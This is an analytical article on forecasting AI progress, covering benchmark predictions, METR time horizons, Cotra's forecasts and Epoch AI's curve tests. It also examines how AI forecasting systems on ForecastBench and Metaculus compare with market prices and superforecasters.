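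A score that combines all 38 questions also depends on the mix of topics. If the organisers had asked more questions about AI benchmarks, the no-change rule would have done worse and the trend rule probably better. More questions about direct air capture or nuclear attacks would have favoured the no-change rule. The result that individuals beat neither rule is therefore an average over fields that call for different forecasts.

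The tournament's short-run scores did not help settle the disagreement over existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

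## Forecasts of AI capability

In August 2021, a year before the tournament whose participants underestimated AI, the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned similar predictions. Professional forecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind estimated the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two were MATH and MMLU, the tests of competition mathematics and exam knowledge that the tournament later used. The third, Something-Something V2, tests whether a system recognises actions in short videos. The fourth was a version of CIFAR-10, an image-recognition test, in which an adversary slightly alters each picture to fool the system.

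| Benchmark | Best score, August 2021 | Median forecast for June 2022 | Outcome, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 43.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something V2 | about 70% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | about 65% | 70.4% | 66.1% |

A no-change forecast would have missed by 43 points on MATH, 24 on MMLU and about 5 on the videos, and the forecasters did better on all three. Progress on the altered images had nearly stopped, so a no-change forecast would have missed by only about a point there, while the forecasters missed by 4.

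The MATH benchmark was only a few months old when forecasters made their predictions in August 2021, so they had no trend to extend. Their median forecast for June 2025 was 52%, and Google's Minerva model scored within two points of that three years early.

By June 2022 a forecaster had two data points, enough to draw a trend line. The next table applies three rules to the 2021 and 2022 scores and compares the forecasts with the scores a year later, when GPT-4 held the MMLU record. The last rule extends a straight line in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a score p, so its forecasts can never pass 100%.

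| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50% | 68% |
| Straight line | 102% | 96% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 96% | 87% |
| Outcome | about 70% | 86% |

The no-change forecast was again far too low on both MMLU and MATH. On MATH, the straight-line forecast had an even larger error and exceeded 100% within a year. The log-odds forecast was almost exactly right on MMLU but 26 points too high on MATH, where the first jump in scores had been unusually large.

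A capped score also stops measuring progress once models approach the cap. Scores on MMLU rose only to about 89% in the year after GPT-4, partly because some of its answer keys are wrong. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated in little more than a year. The best model solved about 5% of it at its launch in July 2025, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%. A no-change forecast of a score that high is nearly certain to be accurate, but it doesn't indicate how much better the next model will be.

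### Measuring AI ability in human working time

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a measure with no upper limit, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

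METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average would. Where METR lacks reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

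METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ).

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h, and β sets how steeply success falls with task length. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These horizons imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. These are averages over very different tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

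The original paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, removed some flawed ones and raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. It cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These revisions made the trend steeper for the same models, but the new rate was within the confidence interval of the old one.

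### Forecasts against later measurements

The next table extrapolates the horizons of two models that held the record at release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). It uses both the original seven-month doubling time and the faster 131-day one. Figures are in hours, with METR's 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Forecast from | For | No change | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days | Measured |
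|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | GPT-5, Aug 2025 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 (1.0–4.5) |
| Feb 2025 | Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.2 | 4.8 (1.8–20.4) |
| Feb 2025 | Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 12 (5.3–66) |
| Feb 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 19.9 | about 40 |
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 7.8 | 12 (5.3–66) |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 25.4 | about 40 |

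Each figure comes from the version of the suite in use at the time, so the table lists Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours when it is an outcome and at 5.3 hours, its version 1.1 estimate, when it is a starting point. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is the least certain. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the model can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which the table counts as 40 hours.

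The no-change forecast was typically wrong by a factor of 8.6. The forecast that assumed a seven-month doubling time was typically wrong by a factor of 3, and the one that assumed a 131-day doubling time by a factor of 1.6. On a logarithmic scale, these two forecasts have skill scores of 0.74 and 0.95 relative to the no-change forecast. Leaving out GPT-6 Astra hardly changes the scores. But the six rows contain only four outcomes, and METR measured all four with related sets of tasks.

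The 131-day column also benefits from hindsight in the rows that start in February 2025, because METR published that rate eleven months later. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecast based on the 2024 pace would have fallen between those in the two trend columns.

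Forecasts of faster-than-trend growth were sometimes too high. Greenblatt thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was a real possibility, but GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, included a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. According to a comment under tdo's post, the curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The best model measured that year reached about half an hour. A no-change forecast from the spring, at 15 to 20 minutes, would have been too low by a factor of about two, while the curve was too high by a factor of about eight.

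### Running out of long tasks

The confidence intervals widen down the table because the suite has few tasks hard enough to test the newest models. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so wide that its lower end equals the no-change forecast from Opus 4.5. The improvement is more certain than this interval suggests, because both models attempted the same tasks and any luck in the choice of tasks affects both alike.

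METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December 2025 to February 2026, described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Several prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still had no published horizon. It could therefore be impossible to score a forecast for the end of 2026, even if the forecast is right about the models.

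METR responded with a new set of longer and more open-ended tasks, which it described in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Faisal puts the updated doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase each year.

In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* also put the current pace at tenfold a year, but predicted that it would fall back in 2026 or 2027. Its argument was that AI companies were rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and that this growth would have to slow once the stage took up a sizeable share of all computing. The time horizons showed no slowdown by November 2026, so the forecast now depends on one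 in 2027.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon of any model by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were around 15 and 40 hours. She explained her method a month later in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence. Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. She raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up.

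Her median was close to the trend in the data available at the time. METR had estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the years since 2023, and extending Opus 4.5's original 4.8 hours at that rate gives 26 hours at the end of December. Two weeks after her forecast, METR's version 1.1 raised the starting point to 5.3 hours and shortened the doubling time to 131 days. This revision of past data alone would have moved the trend forecast to 45 hours, above her 80th percentile.

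Opus 4.6 followed in February. Cotra did not take its estimated 12-hour horizon literally, because the suite had so few long tasks. She gave more weight to the model solving, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. She wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

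Going from 12 hours to 100 in eleven months takes about three doublings, or one every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace in METR's November update. Extending GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours at that pace gives about 80 hours at the end of December, so her February guess may prove somewhat high. Her January median was too low by September, when the outcome had already reached her 80th percentile.

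She also gave a reason to expect the horizon to rise faster than a steady exponential. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but a project that would take one person a year usually consists of many shorter pieces. If an AI agent can reliably do 80-hour pieces, and other agents can divide up the work and keep records, the length of the whole project matters much less. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a project without losing sight of the whole is itself a long task. A colleague had suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of one person. For the short tasks in the original suite, the two measures had been nearly the same.

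By November 2026, Cotra had raised her expectations. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR measured this with an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, and thought AI was the main reason the faster pace had continued.

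Cotra worked out how much the company's researchers must have sped up. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for this product to grow twice as fast. They have to improve 2.5 times as fast if compute supplied a third of the earlier growth, and three times as fast if it supplied half.

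Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work. Cotra raised this to about ten times because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She argued that such a speed-up could compound, and that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year.

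The calculation depends heavily on the square root. If experiments matter more than researchers' work, the same observed doubling of pace implies that their work sped up more, but further speed-ups then add less to progress. The published report redacts the most informative evidence, so the public cannot check it. A single doubling of pace over one year is weak evidence about whether the pace will double again.

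### Epoch AI's test of rival curves

Hindcasts can address whether AI progress had sped up before 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the logarithm of METR's time horizon; Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks; an index of mathematics benchmarks; and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

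The slowest-growing of the eight candidates was a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, which means a constant doubling time. Others bent upwards gradually, and one reached infinity at a finite date. Another had separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for models that do not. The eight did not include a no-change forecast.

Epoch AI scored the curves in a series of hindcasts, adding one data point each time. For the time horizon, the first hindcast date was January 2024. The main score was the error over the following six months.

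The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level there and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best, so progress had been steady. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that recent training has not targeted. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a break with any confidence.

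Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration but does not establish its shape. Someone forecasting in early 2024 could not have chosen the best-performing curve, because the first reasoning models came out only that September. The idea of splitting the data in two came from knowing what had happened, the weakness of hindcasts that Christ described.

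On the capabilities index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scored 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150. Extending the line between them gives a forecast of about 169 for September 2026. The actual best score was 166, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The trend forecast missed by 3 points, and a no-change forecast would have missed by 16. By this measure, the pace of progress held up after August 2025 but did not increase further, while METR's horizons kept growing faster.

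### How much depends on the tasks

Unlike most of the quantities in earlier comparisons, the time horizon depends on which tasks the testers happened to collect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes over 30 hours. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis, increasingly so as the task suite saturates. When METR corrected one mistake in the curve fitting, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones.

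*WeirdML Time Horizons* used a different set of tasks from METR's to estimate AI's time horizon, the length of task it can do. It put GPT-5 at 14.5 hours and Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, about six and three times METR's figures, respectively. From mid-2023 to early 2026, the horizon doubled every 4.8 months, close to METR's 4.3.

A reanalysis of METR's own data supports the same conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed more. Counting the failures raised them by 28% to 47%, and they would move by a factor of 2.3 if the human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people,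 which could make the doubling time wrong.

For a forecaster, an error in the level matters much less than an error in the growth rate. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, getting its level wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts every forecast date by about five months. Confusing a 131-day doubling time with a seven-month one makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 4.4 after two years, and the error keeps growing.

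Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

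The best models crossed the easy stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, so some of the growth in those years was easier to achieve. The objection weakens the case for treating the whole record as one steady trend, but it does not suggest that the recent pace is exaggerated, because since 2025 the best models have been in the range where each doubling is harder.

### Test tasks and usable work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs because they have a clear specification and an automatic check, and a person starting one knows no more about it than a new employee would. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents scored substantially lower when people judged the whole result instead of running the automatic check.

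Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check success, as in coding and mathematics, so trends measured on such tasks may not carry over to choosing a research direction. METR's November update included tasks without such a check. In one, the models designed new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

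Epoch AI also gave six models some of its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with horizons based on data published by OpenAI and Google on how often their models succeed at tasks their own staff assign. He estimated the METR-style horizons from each model's score on Epoch AI's index. At 80% reliability, these estimates were 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. For the leading model of September 2026, he estimated a METR-style 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's internal data. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much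 more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

Part of the gap may come from tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam himself discusses. Suppose 15% of the tasks that staff hand over are impossible because, for example, a file is missing. A model then has to succeed on 94% of the rest to succeed on 80% overall. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, this makes the 80% horizon five and a half times shorter. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, no model can reach 80% at any length. A small share of impossible tasks can therefore produce a large gap, but by this estimate 15% is not enough to explain a factor of 33.

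Success rates on messier work have also been rising. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. A no-change forecast made in March would have been half the October estimate.

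## AI forecasters against no-change and market-price baselines

Language models also forecast events outside AI, such as elections, share prices and armed conflicts. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the public test that the Forecasting Research Institute still uses to score the models. Nobody knows the answers when the models respond, so the answers cannot be in their training data. The institute releases new questions every two weeks and updates a leaderboard nightly as they resolve.

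### Data series and prediction markets

Each round now has 500 questions. Software generates half of them by applying templates to data series, including economic statistics, share prices, counts of protests and riots, and facts recorded on Wikipedia. One question from September 2025 asked whether a measure of long-run expected inflation would be higher a year later. A system gives a separate probability for each of up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

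The other half comes from four platforms where people forecast the same event. Polymarket is a prediction market, where the dollar price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens is roughly the event's probability. Manifold works similarly with play money, while Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative combine their members' forecasts. The benchmark treats the probabilities from all four platforms as market prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of a Manifold question on whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

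The institute records each price on the day it builds the question set, ten days before the forecasts are due, and includes it in the prompt. The superforecasters it tested in 2024 also saw the prices. Any participant can therefore repeat the price, which amounts to a no-change forecast. Where many people trade, this is hard to beat for the same reason as with currencies.

### Turning a drift into a probability

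A no-change forecast gives a level, but a question such as "will this series be higher?" must be answered with a probability. Taken literally, a forecast that the series will stay at its latest value gives a 0% chance that it will be higher. If the series then rises half the time, the forecast's Brier score is 0.5, twice as bad as the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The random walk with drift μ and yearly noise K gives a better baseline. If its shocks follow a bell curve, the probability that the series is higher after τ years is

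Φ(μτ / (K√τ)) = Φ(μ√τ / K),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. Without drift, this is Φ(0), or 50%, at every horizon. Solar modules have a μ of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, so the probability that they will be cheaper after τ years is Φ(0.67√τ).

A forecaster who estimates the drift from m past changes should be less confident. The possible error in that estimate adds K²τ²/m to the variance, as it did for the trend forecast, and the probability becomes Φ(μ√τ / (K√(1 + τ/m))).

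| Horizon | Solar cheaper, drift known | Solar cheaper, drift estimated from 5 changes | Driftless series lower | Expected Brier score for solar, drift known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.249 |
| 1 year | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.189 |
| 5 years | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| 10 years | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.017 |

Even a trend as strong as solar's barely improves a one-week forecast, but it is almost enough to answer a ten-year question. ForecastBench held its first round in July 2024, so none of its three-year questions will resolve before July 2027. Until then, its results come from shorter horizons, where trends help least.

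Some series without a trend also need a probability far from 50%. One question template is whether a country will have more riots in the next 30 days than its 30-day average over the past year. If all of a country's riots happened in one month out of twelve, only that month was above average, so a sensible baseline is about 8%. Another question was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a world record a month later. A world record is seldom broken in any given month, so the probability of no change should be close to 100%.

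### The Brier Index

Few people can tell whether a Brier score of 0.086 is good. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds (2026), in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, therefore converted it into a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, and a constant 50% forecast scores 50. The superforecasters' 0.086 becomes about 70.6, the score of someone who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not. The index differs from the share of questions a forecaster got right, because someone who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every other event would favor the correct outcome on every question but score only 51.

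Kučinskas and colleagues at first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, rewards forecasters most for stating their true beliefs. A reader pointed out that the square root can break this property, and the Forecasting Research Institute published a correction. If an event has a true chance of 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected index of 58, while a forecast of 100% has one of 70. The square root doesn't change the order on the leaderboard, because the institute takes it after averaging the Brier scores.

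The AI systems and the superforecasters mostly answered different questions, so the institute also subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error. For data series, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from how well everyone who answered did. For market questions, the estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due.

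Suppose the market price is 90% and a system forecasts 80%. If the event happens, the system's error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.01, so the adjusted score (lower is better) is +0.03. If it does not happen, the errors are 0.64 and 0.81, and the adjusted score is −0.17. Someone who always submitted the price on the due date would score zero. Before converting to the index, the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026.

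### Likely parity in July 2026

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median in overall accuracy. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, which means that two equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large 41% of the time. The p-values for the others were between 0.14 and 0.16.

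A high p-value does not prove parity, because it can come from too little data as well as from equal skill. The institute called the results more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, has several models make forecasts and uses another model to combine their reasoning. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on data-series questions in May. In July, Cassi's also became the first to rank above them on market questions. The institute considered this significant because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events, though the prompts for these questions also include a price.

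### The score for copying the price

A month later, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a system would do by submitting only that price. Over 3,175 resolved questions, the price on the due date had a Brier score of 0.0767, while the price shown to forecasters, which was ten days older, scored 0.0843. The delay therefore worsens the score by about 0.0076. Adding this to the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0845, or an index of 70.93.

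| Forecast on market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Price shown in the prompt | 70.9 |
| The institute's basic models, given the price | 68.1 |
| The same models without the price | 51.5 |

The bottom two rows come from an experiment in which the institute ran its own models twice on the same questions, once without the market price and once with it. Without the price, the models were barely better than a constant forecast of 50%. They improved by a median of about 16 points per run when given the price, but would have done better still by copying the price.

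Some models' forecasts nearly matched the market prices they were given. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the best language model on market questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus cautions that a close match does not show how a system reached its answer, since it may have looked up a newer price or arrived at a similar number independently.

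Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, against the market price on the due date. After a correction for testing many entries at once, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none were significantly better. The entries include models from as far back as 2024, so this result describes the typical entry better than the best current ones. On the leaderboard itself, 204 of 273 entries scored no higher than the price in the prompt.

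Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the market price before the correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two should be considered separately because other people had named them before the analysis began. This is a fair argument for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human reference since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out in July because it had the top score. Most of the questions behind that score were probably also in the August data, and a system picked for its high score will tend to pass a test on the same questions.

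The superforecasters beat the market price by a moderate margin. On their 57 resolved market questions, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, a skill of 0.17 against the due-date price. No participant could submit that price, so this comparison is somewhat stricter than one with the price they saw.

The benchmark's design once made copying the market price even more attractive. In the 2024 version, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the market's latest price. They also replaced missing market forecasts with the due-date price, so a model that skipped every market question would have tied with the market. The institute now replaces missing forecasts with 50% and requires systems to answer 95% of the questions.

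### An index that moves when the forecasts do not

In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters a market index of 80.3, against 75.8 for the best AI system. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although they had made all their forecasts in July 2024 and their adjusted Brier score was still −0.0173.

The average difficulty of the market questions had risen by 37%, and the institute adds this average back before converting to the index. Harder questions therefore lower every index and narrow the gaps between them. The superforecasters were 4.0 points above the due-date price in April and 3.3 points above it in August. A reader who compares indices from different months can easily mistake a change in the questions for a change in skill. The adjusted Brier score avoids this because its zero point for market questions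 is always the market's own error.

### Objections to a human score from 2024

In response to the July announcement, Good Judgment objected that the AI systems were being compared with a single set of human forecasts. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in people staying ahead of AI, but the institute also lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

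On market questions, the comparison assumes that superforecasters would still beat the market by as much as they did in 2024. If markets have become more accurate since then, for instance because more people trade on them, that lead would be harder to achieve now, and the 2024 score would overstate how well superforecasters would do today. The score would understate their ability if discussion and updating would have improved their forecasts.

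Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* test of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. An AI system tied with the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. For example, in September 2025 they held at 100% for a rate cut while the market was in the low 90s. On a single decision, a correct forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by 0.0064 in Brier score. The US central bank makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen.

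The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results were public by early December.

### Systems that add something to the price

The market price is a baseline for only half of the questions. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Murphy built a baseline for all of them that needs no language model. It uses the market price for market questions and, for questions about data series, the share of similar past questions whose answer was yes, calculated for each source and type of question.

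He compared it with his own system and four leading entries on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The table gives the Brier Index without the difficulty adjustment.

| Forecaster | Market questions | Data series | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's system | 85.2 | 62.4 | 73.8 |
| Cassi (2025 version) | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| GPT-5 with the price, no search | 80.4 | 60.1 | 70.2 |
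| Foresight-32B | 82.3 | 57.6 | 70.0 |
| Baseline without a language model | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.6 | 61.4 | 69.5 |

Only Murphy's system significantly beat the baseline overall and on market questions. On data series, GPT-5 and Grok beat it too. Grok and Foresight-32B answered only about half of the questions, so their scores are not directly comparable with the others, but Murphy compared each model with the baseline on the questions it had answered. He describes the data-series baseline as weak because it ignores each series' history. A baseline probability based on each series' drift and noise would be harder to beat, at least at long horizons.

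Murphy's system keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and updates both after every search. It runs five times per question and averages the results. On market questions, it scored 77.1 without the market price, well below the 81.5 for the price alone, and about 84 when it was given the price. Its forecasts without the price were therefore less accurate than the price alone, but its research added information that the price did not reflect.

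The result comes from a hindcast of Murphy's own system, while the rival systems forecast live. In a hindcast, web searches can return pages written after the forecast date. Murphy added four safeguards against this, but an audit found that 1.5% of the search results still leaked later information. Leakage can inflate scores, as a version that he deliberately allowed to read later pages gained 14 points on market questions.

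Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, reported a similar pattern for a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, but on 1,610 questions from busier prediction markets it was slightly less accurate than the market price. Its forecasts combined with the price were more accurate than the price alone.

A little algebra shows how a less accurate forecaster can help. Let a be the mean squared error of the price, b that of the system, and c the average product of their errors on the same questions. A forecast that puts a weight w on the system and 1 − w on the price has a mean squared error of

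(1 − w)²a + 2w(1 − w)c + w²b.

For a small w, this is below a whenever c is less than a. This condition doesn't depend on b, though the best weight does. If a is 0.08, b is 0.10 and c is 0.07, the best weight on the system is a quarter, and the error falls from 0.080 to 0.0775. A system that copies the price has a c equal to a, so mixing it in changes nothing. A system that makes different mistakes from the market can reduce the error even though it ranks below the market.

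*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting firm Vaticinus, measured how much LLM forecasts add to the market price across 25 ForecastBench rounds and about 371,000 forecasts. The researchers fitted a model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then checked how much adding each system's forecast improved the fit. On average, adding the forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by about 0.1%. This gain did not increase between 2024 and 2026, although the models became much more capable. Adding the superforecasters' forecasts from July 2024 raised the probability by about 9%.

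That human figure comes from one round in which 23 people together answered 56 different market questions. Most of the AI forecasts came from models the institute runs with standard prompts. Outside teams submitted systems that can search and use other tools, and these did somewhat better, though Vaticinus considers that evidence fragile. Their advantage fits Murphy's experiments, in which turning off web search lowered the score on market questions by 8.4 points. A larger model given the same prompt can add little to a price that already reflects the news.

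### Bots against professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus also runs contests between AI systems and people, but it collects new human forecasts each season. Ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls professionals, spend up to three days on each question and can discuss it with one another. The bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one and does the same for the ten bots that did best on other questions.

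The score for each question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are those given to the actual outcome. A score of 0 is a tie, and a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

| Contest | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
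| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 |

Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the gap between professional forecasters and bots nearly vanished in spring 2026. The professionals were more accurate on 64% of the 99 questions, but when the bots were more accurate, their margin tended to be larger. The bots did better on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, though there were few questions of each type.

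In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. By summer only four did, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (1 December 2026). Choosing good bots mattered more than adding bots. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, while the best ten scored −0.26.

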